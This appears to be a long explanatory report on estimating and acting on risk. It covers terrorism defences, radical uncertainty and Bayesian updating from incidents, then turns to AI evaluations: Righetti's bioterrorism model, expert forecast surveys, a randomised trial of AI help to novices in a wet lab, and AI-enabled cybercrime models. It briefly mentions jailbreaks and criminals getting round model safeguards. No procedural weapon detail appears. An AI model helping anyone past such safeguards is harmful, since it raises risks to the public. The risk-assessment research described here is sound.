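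Allowing for mistakes raises a very small risk estimate, because almost any other figure would be higher. An estimate like 5%, however, could be wrong in either direction. If it comes from a calibrated source, the source's record already includes its mistakes, so an official who raises the estimate to allow for faulty reasoning counts them twice. The correction is appropriate for estimates too small to check. By the rule of three, it would take about 3 million uneventful cases to show that a risk is below one in a million.

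Some estimates are so small that they can only describe the risk assuming the physics is right. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist speaking in Oxford put the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider below 10⁻⁴⁰. The chance that some assumption behind that figure is wrong must be far greater.

The threat narrative does not help estimate the chance of catastrophe if the reasoning is faulty (the 1 in 100), and the answer depends heavily on this figure.

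| Chance of catastrophe if the reasoning is faulty | Overall probability | Precaution worth buying above 4 in a million? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 101 in a million | Yes |
| 1 in 100 | 11 in a million | Yes |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2 in a million | No |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.1 in a million | No |

Ord and colleagues admit that the chance of disaster given an error in the safety argument is the hardest term to estimate. In their illustration for the Large Hadron Collider, society accepts up to 1,000 expected deaths, and one safety argument in 10,000 contains a serious error. For the collider to be acceptable, the chance of disaster given an error would then have to be below 0.15%, and they think it would be overly bold to assume so without a further argument. But anyone who puts it at 1% needs an argument as well, because a mistake in a safety analysis doesn't necessarily mean the danger is real. The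 analysis of the American collider was flawed because it treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although nobody would be here to notice if the Earth had not survived. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out after the collider had been running for five years, and when they corrected for it, they put the risk from accelerators below one in a trillion per year.

A threat model is more useful here than a narrative because its list of steps shows what else would have to go wrong after a mistake. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano took this approach in a later study of the Large Hadron Collider. They first argued that any black hole would decay almost at once. If that were wrong, a stable black hole ought to keep its electric charge, and if charged black holes were harmful, we would already have seen the harm from those made by cosmic rays. If that were wrong too, the long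 lives of certain dense stars would still rule out black holes that could consume the Earth quickly. If two arguments are independent and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being faulty, the chance that both are faulty is 1 in a million, and the allowance for mistakes in the example falls from 10 in a million to 0.01 in a million. Arguments that share a theory are not independent, so the real gain would be smaller.

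Whether the correction applies at all also depends on having a plausible mechanism. Critics have said that Ord and colleagues' argument implies we shouldn't drop a pencil, since nobody can prove that this won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that with no plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy it, so the two possibilities cancel out. A good threat model breaks that tie by giving a reason to think that one choice is more dangerous than the other, though it doesn't show how much more dangerous.

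### The attackers may respond to the defences

Unlike earthquakes, terrorists can find out what a defender expects and do something else. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, argue that attackers choose between targets using information the defender may lack, including what they learn while planning. If so, a probability based only on the defender's present knowledge can lead to the wrong defences, even when it comes from a well-calibrated expert.

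In their most extreme example, an attacker learns how the defender ranks five possible attacks. The attacker avoids the top two because the defender may be ready for them, and the bottom two because they may be too unlikely to succeed. Only the third-ranked attack can then happen, whatever order the experts chose.

Keeping the ranking secret doesn't solve the problem. Brown and Cox imagine an attacker with two plans, A with a 30% chance of success and B with a 60% chance, either of which would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can cut the deaths from one plan to 100,000, or split the budget and cut the deaths from each to 200,000. If the attacker knows only these probabilities, they will choose B because it is likelier to succeed, and protecting against B is best. But the attacker may be able to find out in advance whether B will work, and switch to A if it won't. The table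 shows expected deaths, calculated from Brown and Cox's figures. In the last row, the attacker uses A if both plans would work.

| What the attacker can find out in advance | Protect against B only | Split the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B will work | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each plan will work | 342,000 | 144,000 |

Brown and Cox think a defender who doesn't know what the attacker can find out should choose the option whose worst expected result is least bad. Here that means splitting the budget, which never leads to more than 144,000 expected deaths.

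Records of past attacks can mislead for a similar reason. In another of their invented examples, 46% of type A attacks have succeeded and only 11% of type B, so the defender plans to protect against type A. But trained attackers carried out most of the type A attacks, and ordinary members carried out nearly all of the type B attacks. Among trained attackers, type B succeeded 91% of the time and type A 50%. Among ordinary members, type B succeeded 10% of the time and type A 5%. Type B therefore works about twice as well for both groups, and a defender who protects against type A will push attackers towards type B.

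An adversary's ability to adapt is a reason to examine the threat model closely, but the result may be that a popular protective measure isn't worth its price. Suppose guards would prevent half of the loss from an attack on a federal building, but half of that benefit disappears because the group attacks an unguarded building instead. The fraction of the loss that the guards prevent falls from 50% to 25%, and the action threshold rises from 4% to 8%. An official whose estimate is 5% should then decline the guards.

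Defenders of conventional methods answer that analysts can also estimate how attackers will adapt. *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (Ezell, Bennett and colleagues, 2010), to which Brown and Cox were responding, suggests estimating the probability of an attack under the current defences and reassessing it whenever the defences change. For example, protecting airliners against shoulder-fired missiles should make terrorists less inclined to use such missiles. Ezell and colleagues admit that it is nearly impossible to know whether an adversary has noticed a new defence. In a reply, *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011), Brown and Cox insist that analysts cannot account for knowledge that only the attacker has.

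An analyst who doesn't know what the attacker will discover can still estimate how likely each discovery is. Brown and Cox do this when they give the attacker a 60% chance of finding that plan B will work. They accept that analysts can model what an attacker may learn, and mainly object when analysts leave it out. Even the choice to split the budget can depend on a probability. If the attacker can find out either nothing or whether B will work, splitting is better only when the chance of finding out about B is above 62.5%. A defender with good reason to put that chance at 10% should protect against B alone.

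How well people can estimate adaptation is a separate question. *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling* proposes that the defender model the attacker's decision. The defender assigns probabilities to the attacker's possible aims and beliefs, then calculates how often each attack would be the attacker's best choice. The attacker's beliefs include beliefs about the defender, whose beliefs in turn include beliefs about the attacker, so the analysis could continue indefinitely. Rios and Rios Insua stop when the defender has no more information to add.

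Gomez, Rios and colleagues (2024), in *Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition*, tested a simple form of decomposition with 96 people in Spain in April 2019. The participants forecast three decisions, such as whether Theresa May, then the British prime minister, would call an election within 30 days. They first gave a probability directly. Then, for the May question, they estimated how good her chances of winning would have to be before she called an election, and how good they really were. The researchers combined these two estimates using four formulas, three of which produced better Brier scores than the direct forecasts. The fourth, which assumed that the decision-maker would certainly act if the chances were good enough, did worse.

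The improvement is less impressive than it sounds. About half of the combined forecasts still scored worse than a forecast of 50% would have. One of the successful formulas can't produce a probability below 27% or above 73%, so some of its advantage probably came from pulling extreme answers toward 50%, which also helped Friedman's overconfident officials. A formula with those limits would be useless for an attack whose probability is 1% or 5%. The forecasts also covered only three events, and the people making the decisions had less reason than terrorists to hide their plans.

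Brown and Cox, by contrast, are too pessimistic when they cite Tetlock's work to suggest that expert forecasts of political events are slightly worse than random guesses. The Canadian analysts did far better than that on questions that included whether countries would start wars. Their record gives some hope for forecasts about adversaries in general, but not for forecasts of rare attacks by small groups trying to surprise everyone.

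### Some dangers may not have a usable probability

The economist Frank Knight argued in 1921 that people often face uncertainty they cannot measure. John Kay and Mervyn King revived the idea in 2020, calling it radical uncertainty. NYU Stern's *Radical Uncertainty*, a page about their book, contrasts this kind of uncertainty with roulette wheels and insurers' tables, where probability theory works. Under radical uncertainty, past data are not a useful guide because nobody understands well enough what produces the outcomes.

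In *Conviction Narrative Theory*, Johnson, Bilovich and Tuckett (2022) give the example of a virus that is still mutating. They think the question "How likely is someone to die from it if infected in six months?" has no answer, because the virus will have changed in unknowable ways. In other cases people can't even list the possible outcomes, so they can't assign probabilities to them.

According to Johnson and colleagues, people in this position rely on narratives. They settle on the explanation that feels right, use it to imagine what would follow from each option, and choose the option whose imagined future they feel best about. A widow who hears a noise at night may decide it is a burglar, not the cat. She imagines being attacked if she investigates, losing her possessions if she stays in bed, and scaring the burglar off if she takes a baseball bat, so she takes the bat. *The role of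 conviction and narrative in decision-making under radical uncertainty* (Tuckett and Nikolic, 2017), an earlier account of the theory, also stresses that narratives make people feel convinced enough to act.

This theory describes how people decide. It shows that they should decide this way only if we also assume that a causal account guides action better than a made-up number. That assumption has some merit, because an official can work out what guards would do from a threat model but not from an invented 5%. However, Johnson and colleagues also think that people usually imagine just one future for each option. An official who imagines only the bombing that follows a decision not to hire guards can't treat a 5% danger differently from a 0.1% one. If the theory is right, it explains how probability neglect comes about, but it doesn't justify deciding this way when a good estimate exists.

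Kay and King advise decision-makers to ask what is going on before they calculate anything. As a review in UnHerd observes, they praise Obama for deciding what to do about the Abbottabad compound without combining his advisers' probabilities. This is a strange example for them to rely on, because the possible answers were obvious (bin Laden was either in the compound or not) and the advisers' disagreement didn't make the question unanswerable. Their comments on Iraq are more helpful. In *The Point Of Probabilities*, they trace the failures there to a prevailing narrative that too few people had challenged, so they clearly don't think any convincing story is good enough.

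The main objection to doing without probabilities is that the official still has to choose, and hiring or declining the guards amounts to judging that the chance of an attack is above or below 4%. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares warnings about AI with the engineers' warnings before the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, makes a similar point. The engineers had no large statistical trials either. When doing nothing is one of the options, decision-makers have to use rough and disputed probabilities because they have nothing better.

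An official may buy guards without having the 4% figure in mind. *Psychological frameworks augment even classical decision theories* (2023) finds no necessary conflict between psychological frameworks and classical decision theory, since the classical theory assumes very little about psychology. People can reach their choices through stories and still choose consistently, but their consistency is worth checking. If stories lead an official to guard 30 buildings in every six-month period, each decision makes sense only if the risk to that building is above 4%. Together, the decisions imply an average of at least 1.2 attempted attacks every six months, or 12 over five years. If none occur in five years, either the guards are deterring attackers remarkably well or the stories have made the official too willing to buy guards.

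The argument is right that an official may have no grounds for a precise figure, but a rough range is often enough. Suppose the official knows only that the chance of an attack is between 0.5% and 20%. The lock on the side door is worth buying anywhere in that range, because its threshold is 0.1%. The guards are worth hiring in only part of the range, so the official might pay for more investigation first or look for a cheaper measure. Radical uncertainty is not a reason to buy the expensive measure just because the story behind it is the clearest.

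### A striking incident may be new evidence

People often revise their view of a danger after a single dramatic event, and sometimes they are right to. How much they should revise it depends on how many opportunities there were for such an event to happen.

Suppose a building has a new bomb scanner. Most scanners of this type miss a bomb once in 10,000 runs, but a faulty one misses a bomb once in 100. Before any tests, the official thinks there is a 10% chance that this scanner is faulty. Then a tester carries a fake bomb past it and all the way to the director's office. If this happened during a series of 100 test runs, a faulty scanner had a 63.4% chance of at least one miss (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), and a good one had a chance of about 1%. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the scanner is faulty is now

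(0.1 × 0.634) / (0.1 × 0.634 + 0.9 × 0.00995) ≈ 88%.

The official is right to be alarmed. But if the testers made 100,000 runs, even a good scanner would almost certainly miss at least one bomb, so the story about the director's office is almost no evidence of how reliable the scanner is.

| Number of runs | Chance that the scanner is faulty, after at least one miss |
|---|---|
| 100 | 88% |
| 1,000 | 54% |
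| 10,000 | 15% |
| 100,000 | 10% |

The story is equally vivid in every row. A less vivid failure of the same kind would have been just as good as evidence.

The strongest objection to learning from incidents is that people who hear about one seldom know how many runs there were. Testers and journalists pass on the run in which the fake bomb reached the director's office and forget the thousands in which nothing happened, and the same can be true of incidents involving AI systems. An official who starts out thinking that 100 runs and 100,000 runs are equally likely should end up at only about 15%, not halfway between 10% and 88%. A miss is much more likely in 100,000 runs than in 100, so hearing about one suggests that there were many runs.

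The official should also ask for the number of misses. In 100,000 runs a faulty scanner would miss about 1,000 bombs and a good one about 10. If the tester with the fake bomb was the only one to get through, the official can practically rule out a faulty scanner, even though the same incident raised the probability of one to 88% after 100 runs.

Incidents can also expose mistakes in an estimate. In the physicists' example, about 10 of the 11 chances in a million came from faulty reasoning, so if the catastrophe happened, there would be about a 91% chance that the reasoning had been faulty. To find such mistakes before a catastrophe, Ord and colleagues suggest checking whether the same analysis correctly predicts smaller and more common accidents. If it predicts one minor accident in ten years and there have been six, the official has a good reason to distrust its estimates for large ones.

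### How to tell a reasoned override from discounting

Suppose analysts put the chance of an attack at 2%, below the official's 4% threshold, and the official wants to hire the guards anyway. A colleague can ask what information was missing from the estimate, what the probability is once that information is added, and what would reverse the decision.

For example, the official might say that the police have just confirmed that the group has explosives, which the analysts didn't know when they wrote their report. This is a possible "broken leg", but it is worth calling the analysts to check. If they had already assumed that the group had explosives, the official would be counting the same evidence twice. An official who can only say that the report was chilling has not named any missing information.

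To revise the probability, the official has to judge how much more likely this discovery is if the group is going to attack than if it isn't. If it is four times as likely, the odds of an attack rise from 2:98 to 8:98, or a probability of about 7.5%, and the guards are worth hiring. If it is only twice as likely, the probability is 3.9%, and the guards are still not worth hiring. The official may not be able to tell whether it is three times or six times as likely, but can still decide, because both put the probability above 4%.

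Some good reasons for giving the threat model more weight do not change the probability estimate. If the official expects the group to move to another target, that changes the fraction of the loss that guards would prevent. If the public especially dreads this kind of attack, that changes the size of the loss. The official should say which figure has changed and by how much.

Before hiring the guards, the official should also write down what would be reason enough to send them home, such as an arrest or proof that the explosives were for a quarry. If nothing would be, the official is discounting the estimate.

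An articulate official can invent answers to all of these questions, and good overrides can look much like bad ones, as they did among the bail judges. An agency can better judge whether overrides improve its estimates by recording the original and revised probabilities each time and later comparing their Brier scores. Attacks are too rare for this to give quick results, but officials could also forecast the steps in the threat model, such as whether the group has explosives. The agency would often learn those answers within weeks.

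## From an AI evaluation result to an estimate of harm

The official deciding about guards usually had a probability to use or override, but people who decide about AI models often have only a test result. A capability evaluation measures what an AI system can do, or can help a person do. Testers might report, for example, that a new model is better than expert virologists at working out why an experiment with a virus has failed. That result doesn't give the probability of an epidemic, even though it is a number from a careful test. It is also easy to turn into a threat narrative in which a terrorist asks the model for help and starts an epidemic.

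To get from the test result to that probability, someone has to estimate how many people would try to cause an epidemic, whether the test resembles what they would have to do, how much the model would raise their chance of success (the uplift), and how many of them would be stopped by safeguards. Comparing the risk with the cost of a safeguard also requires an estimate of how many people an epidemic would kill. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, object that AI developers set thresholds for capabilities, which are only a source of risk, and do not measure the risk itself. If ten times as many people would try as an analyst assumed, the risk is about ten times the estimate, and testing the model would not reveal the mistake.

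### A model of lone attackers

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates most of these links for one kind of attack, in which up to five people who take no orders from a state or terrorist organisation release an engineered virus and start an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. Righetti works at GovAI, a non-profit that researches AI governance.

Righetti asks what would happen if future AI systems passed two tests and nobody had added further safeguards. In the first, a randomised trial, STEM graduates try to make an influenza virus in a laboratory within three months, and AI raises the share who succeed by 10 percentage points. In the second, graduates use AI to plan an attack, and judges chosen by the US national security community give the plans an average score of 7 out of 9.

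The table gives his central estimates, with an arrow wherever AI changes one. The last row multiplies the rows above it.

| | Biology PhDs | STEM graduates | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough money to try | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Share who could make the virus in a laboratory | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Share of those who would get past screening, police and other obstacles | 67% | 26% | 26% |
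| Number who would try each year, per million able to | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Chance that an attack becomes an epidemic | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Annual chance of an epidemic | 0.12% → 0.24% | 0.03% → 0.69% | 0.01% → 0.21% |

(Righetti's own tables label the third row as the share who would be caught, but his totals only make sense if it is the share who get through.)

Adding up the last row gives an annual chance of about 0.16% without AI and 1.1% with it. Righetti gave each quantity a range instead of a single value and had a computer draw from the ranges many times. His central results are 0.15% without AI (90% range 0.02% to 1.4%) and 1.0% with it (90% range 0.15% to 13%). Much of the uncertainty concerns quantities that affect both results, such as how many people would ever try, so the overlap between the two ranges doesn't mean AI might make no difference.

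GovAI's summary of *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* gives lower figures, a rise from 0.1% to 0.6%. In the full report, these are the median answers of 11 reviewers, six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts). Their typical 90% ranges were 0.01% to 1% without AI and 0.1% to 3.3% with it. The reviewers read Righetti's draft before answering, so their agreement with him is weaker support than it looks.

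Only part of the increase comes from what the laboratory test would measure. If AI raised the success rate of STEM graduates from 1% to 11% and changed nothing else, the annual chance would rise from 0.16% to about 0.47%, a third of the full increase. Righetti also assumes that AI would help PhDs and other people in the laboratory, and that twice as many graduates and other people would try once they knew AI could help them. Without that doubling, the annual chance would be 0.69% instead of 1.1%, so nearly half of the increase depends on it. The doubling is plausible, but a trial with law-abiding volunteers can't test it.

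In the model, the share of people who get past the obstacles stays the same with AI, because Righetti assumes that the lower ability of the extra people who reach that stage cancels out the benefit of better attack plans. A reader who saw only that an AI model had passed both tests would probably expect each result to raise a number in the table.

Righetti estimates that an epidemic of this kind would kill 2.5 million people, with a range from 100,000 to 10 million. He puts expected deaths at 2,000 a year without AI and 14,000 with it, and values the difference at about $100 billion a year, with a range from $10 billion to $1 trillion. A safeguard that costs $50 million a year and prevents half of the added harm would break even if that harm were only $100 million a year, a hundredth of the bottom of the range. If a developer could avoid the harm only by withholding a model that brings the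 public $60 billion a year in benefits, the decision would depend on where in the range the actual harm falls.

Righetti's central figures are medians, but the threshold formula needs an average. His ranges extend much further above the median than below it. If the chance of an epidemic with AI follows a log-normal distribution, a common choice for such skewed quantities, its average is about 2.5%, compared with a median of 1%. The scenario leaves out states, larger groups and other weapons such as anthrax, so Righetti suggests treating the result as a lower bound on the biological risk from such an AI system.

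### What experts said a test result would mean

Another approach is to ask experts for the overall probability and let them work out the links in their heads. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a 2025 survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters. They estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI had matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about troubleshooting experiments.

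Most participants thought AI would not reach that level until after 2030. But when the institute checked with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, it found that OpenAI's o3 model had reached it by April 2025. AI had probably also met another of the survey's conditions, performing strongly on long written questions about biological threats.

AI may have passed the test so early because it is improving faster than the experts thought, which would be a reason to worry more, or because the test was easier than they thought, in which case passing it means less. The survey can't show which explanation is right, so it doesn't follow that the experts' estimate is now 1.5%. When the institute later surveyed a different group, after o3's result, the median estimate for a similar event was again 0.3%. Because the groups differed, nobody necessarily changed their mind, but the later forecasters clearly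 did not treat the test result as multiplying the risk by five.

The median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make an influenza virus, but at 1.5% if AI had scored well on a written test. The test matters mainly as a sign that AI could help people in a laboratory, so it is odd that a good score led to a higher estimate than the help itself. The experts may have reasoned that a model as good as top virologists could also assist trained scientists. They may also have answered each question without comparing it to the other, as Tversky and Kahneman's forecasters did with the invasion of Poland.

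In the scenario where half of non-experts could make influenza, the median forecast fell from 1.25% to 0.4% when two safeguards were assumed. Developers would protect their models against jailbreaks (prompts designed to bypass a model's safeguards), and the law would require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. Having both safeguards would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk, but this estimate is a judgement about measures that nobody had tested in combination, and an AI developer controls only some of them.

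The institute says the generalist forecasters gave answers similar to the experts'. Most of the disagreement is between individuals. Among Righetti's 11 reviewers, some gave 90% ranges for the same quantity that did not overlap. In the institute's later survey, a quarter of the forecasters put the risk at 0.005% or less and a quarter put it at 1% or more. If a measure is worth taking only when the risk is above 0.1%, a decision-maker seeing only the median of 0.3% would take it, without knowing that at least a quarter of the forecasters gave estimates too low to justify it.

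### The laboratory trial

Both approaches depend on how much AI helps an untrained person in a laboratory, and a written test can't measure that. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) measured it directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Righetti was one of the trial's senior authors.

Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked alone in a well-equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The core tasks were to keep human cells alive and growing, to assemble pieces of DNA, and to produce a virus that laboratories use to carry genes into cells. The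 participants received goals but no instructions, and had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the samples did not know who had used AI.

Five people in the internet group (6.6%) and four in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three core tasks. The AI group did better at growing cells, where 69% succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. The AI group also got further on average. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group reached the step.

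Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues used a statistical model to pool results from all five of the trial's tasks, including measuring small volumes of liquid and measuring genetic material. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. For the core sequence, the estimate was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. AI might therefore have made people anywhere from somewhat less likely to more than twice as likely to succeed. The researchers chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison.

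The trial turned out to be too small. Hong and colleagues had expected 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete the core tasks, and 150 people would have been enough to detect that difference. At the success rate they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

The trial's planned comparison is consistent with the 10-point rise in Righetti's scenario. Its upper limit is AI multiplying success by 2.62, which would take the rate from 6.6% to about 17%, a rise of nearly 11 points. The upper limit in the pooled analysis is a factor of 2.35, a rise of about 9 points. Neither result shows whether Righetti's scenario is possible, because his test requires people to make an influenza virus from start to finish, and the trial used separate and partly simplified tasks.

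Righetti's model gives a rough estimate of how uplift of this size would affect risk. If AI multiplied everyone's laboratory success by 1.4 and changed nothing else, the annual chance of an epidemic would rise from 0.16% to 0.23%. If it multiplied success by 2.62, the top of the interval, the chance would rise to 0.42%. The effect on risk is modest even then, provided that AI doesn't also persuade more people to try.

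### What the trial leaves open about current models

The trial tested models from mid-2025, and some of the reasons they helped so little may not apply to later models. When participants assembled DNA, the models often gave them wrong sequences and the wrong materials. Hong and colleagues point out that newer models built for biology make fewer such errors. Other difficulties may last longer. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any AI model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching someone than by reading instructions.

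The participants may also have used the models badly. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work, although the models could have examined one. But people who used AI more were not clearly better at growing cells, so encouraging more use might not have helped. Novices may lack the knowledge to notice a wrong answer or ask the right follow-up question. This could explain why models that do well on experts' questions were of limited use to them.

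In some ways the trial was easier than a real attempt. The participants had a working laboratory and all the materials, and nobody was looking for them. They were also paid by the hour and attended an average of 37 of the 39 sessions, whereas Righetti estimates that only about a third of would-be attackers who put in one month of effort would put in three. But a determined attacker could keep trying for much longer than eight weeks, and with more time the AI group's faster progress through the steps might have led to more successes.

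So the trial does not establish that AI gives novices any uplift, or rule out a large uplift from the models available in October 2026. No published laboratory trial seems to have tested novices with models released in 2026. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) is more recent than the laboratory work but covers only tasks done on a computer. Ten people without a science background answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, and 47 with a science background and programming experience did longer coding tasks. Such a study can test whether AI helps a novice find the right answer, but not whether the novice can then do the laboratory work, as the trial's participants had to.

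### How well forecasters predicted the result

The trial was a rare chance to test forecasts about one of the links. Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists what share of each group in the trial would complete the core tasks. Parry, Williams and colleagues report the median answers in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

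| | Internet only | Internet and AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The superforecasters came closest to the actual success rates. The virologists, who know the work best, were furthest away, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard it is for a beginner. But the virologists did better on the ratio in the last column, which is calculated from the medians. They expected AI to make the smallest proportional difference, and their ratio almost matches the pooled estimate of 1.32. The differences between the groups were not statistically significant, so these results don't show that an agency should consult superforecasters instead of virologists.

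Three months later, 65 of the 77 forecasters learned the result and reconsidered the chance that people would cause an outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 didn't change it and nine raised it. Among the 15 people who had predicted the trial best, the median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

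A small revision seems about right. The forecasters greatly overestimated how well the AI group would do, predicting that 27% of its 77 members, or about 21, would succeed, when only four did. But their definition of an outbreak includes laboratory accidents as well as deliberate releases, and many of the ways one could start don't involve novices. The forecasters also said they would raise their estimate from 0.3% to 0.7% if a repeat of the trial with newer models found that 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without it. They evidently think novices' skill matters, but expect a fivefold increase in their success rate to only about double the risk.

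The forecasters' predictions for future trials look too confident. The median forecaster expected 7% of an AI group to succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and the middle half of the answers ranged only from 6% to 7.5%. Four successes among 77 people are compatible with a true rate of about 1% to 13%, even before allowing for better models. The forecasters had seen the result and each other's answers, which may have brought their predictions closer together than the evidence justified.

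### Models of AI-enabled cybercrime

It should be easier to test whether a capability result can be converted into an estimate of harm for cybercrime than for epidemics. Cyberattacks happen constantly, while there is no long list of past epidemics to check a forecast against. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modeled nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states.

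The estimate of harm for each scenario was the product of the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from each success. In an invented example, 100 gangs each attack 20 small businesses a year, 5% of the attacks succeed, and each success costs $1 million, so the expected damage is $100 million a year. If AI raised the number of gangs to 120, the attempts to 25, the success rate to 7% and the damage to $1.1 million, the total would be $231 million. Modest increases in every factor can more than double the harm, which is easy to miss when each factor is judged separately.

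Murray and colleagues took their baseline, the harm without AI, from case studies and data on past attacks, and asked an expert to review each model. To link the factors to test results, they asked nine cybersecurity experts about a scenario in which criminals lock a small company's files and demand a ransom. For each of a series of increasingly difficult hacking tasks, the experts estimated how the factors would change if the criminals had an AI system that could complete it. They gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those values. They then discussed their reasons and answered again.

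A simulation combined the answers by picking one expert, drawing a value for each factor from that expert's ranges and multiplying the values, many times over. Using one expert's ranges for each draw keeps related opinions together. An expert who expects many more attackers may also expect more of them to succeed, and mixing answers from different experts would hide how far apart their totals are.

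This took so much of the experts' time that Murray and colleagues used a language model to simulate five experts for the other eight scenarios. Where they could compare the two sets of estimates, the human experts expected far larger increases in harm than the model did, in places more than ten times as large. Strangely, AI appeared to reduce the harm in two of the nine scenarios, partly because the language model's ranges were narrower than the baseline's and left out the most damaging possibilities.

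Murray and colleagues say that their figures are not forecasts and that nobody should yet use them directly for decisions. They assume that criminals can get round an AI model's safeguards, and they leave out most of what defenders might do in response. Their method also doesn't account for more people attempting an attack when it becomes more likely to succeed. An effect of this kind contributed nearly half of the increase in Righetti's model.

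*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) also recommends Bayesian networks, the type of model that Murray and colleagues used. A Bayesian network is a diagram of connected factors in which the probability of each depends on those that lead to it. In a model of phishing, one factor might be how convincing AI makes a message and another how often people click on it. When new data arrive about one factor, the network updates the probabilities of the others. Jackson and colleagues use phishing to show how an analyst could turn general concerns into measurable factors, but they don't say what level of risk would be unacceptable.

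### Whether any of these estimates are calibrated

None of these estimates can yet be called calibrated, because none comes from a source with a track record on similar questions. For epidemics, such a record would take centuries to build. The superforecasters have good records, but on other kinds of questions.

Cybercrime models could build up a track record much faster. Murray and colleagues point out in their methods paper that if a model predicted a tenfold rise in damage and the yearly figures stayed flat, the modellers would have to re-examine it. But little of the available data links harm to the use of AI. Criminals don't publish their failures, and victims often conceal attacks, so even if damage rose, analysts might not be able to tell whether AI was responsible.

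The forecasts that people have been able to check have erred in both directions. Most of those surveyed in 2025 expected AI to take years longer than it did to match virologists on a written test. Most of the later forecasters expected AI to help novices in the laboratory much more than it did. Someone who knew about only one of these errors would conclude that forecasters underrate the danger, or that they overrate it. Together, the errors suggest that people find it hard to judge how well a test resembles the real task.

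The estimates are also closer to one body of opinion than to several independent measurements, so their agreement is easy to overrate. Righetti and the Forecasting Research Institute both put the present risk at a few tenths of a percent or less, although they define the event differently. But Righetti used the institute's 2025 survey when he estimated the parts of his model, and the institute used answers to the same survey to decide which superforecasters to recommend as the model's reviewers.

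An estimate without a track record can still help a decision-maker who treats it as a rough range, as the example of the $50 million safeguard shows. Researchers can also check parts of such an estimate within months, for example by measuring how often jailbreaks succeed, how many suspicious DNA orders companies catch, and how many novices complete a task. Another trial could test the forecasters' prediction that 7% of novices would succeed with 2026 models.

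## How AI developers and governments have acted on evaluation results

When a new model does well on a test of dangerous capabilities, its developer has to decide whether to release it, and with what safeguards, before estimates of harm have a track record. Several companies have tried to settle part of that decision beforehand by publishing capability thresholds, levels of AI capability at which they have said they will apply stronger safeguards.

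### Deciding before the test

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of frontier AI safety policies in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reports that twelve developers had published one by December 2025, and that nine of the twelve policies included capability thresholds.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two main levels. A model at the High level could significantly increase existing risks of severe harm, and OpenAI has promised to have safeguards in place before releasing it. A model at the Critical level could create a new kind of threat, and OpenAI has promised to apply safeguards even while developing it. In biology and chemistry, a model is High if it gives novices meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021 did.

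The official who buys guards when the risk is above 4% needs an estimate of that risk to decide. A developer with a capability threshold instead compares test results with a description of what a model can do. It has judged in advance that a model fitting the description would be dangerous enough to justify the safeguards, so it doesn't need a new estimate of the chance of an epidemic each time it tests a model.

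Deciding in advance how to respond to evaluation results makes them harder to ignore or exaggerate. A company about to release a profitable model has a reason to play down an alarming score, and after a startling demonstration, its staff may want stronger measures than the result justifies. If the company has already published how it will respond to each level of capability, it has to depart openly from its policy to underreact or overreact.

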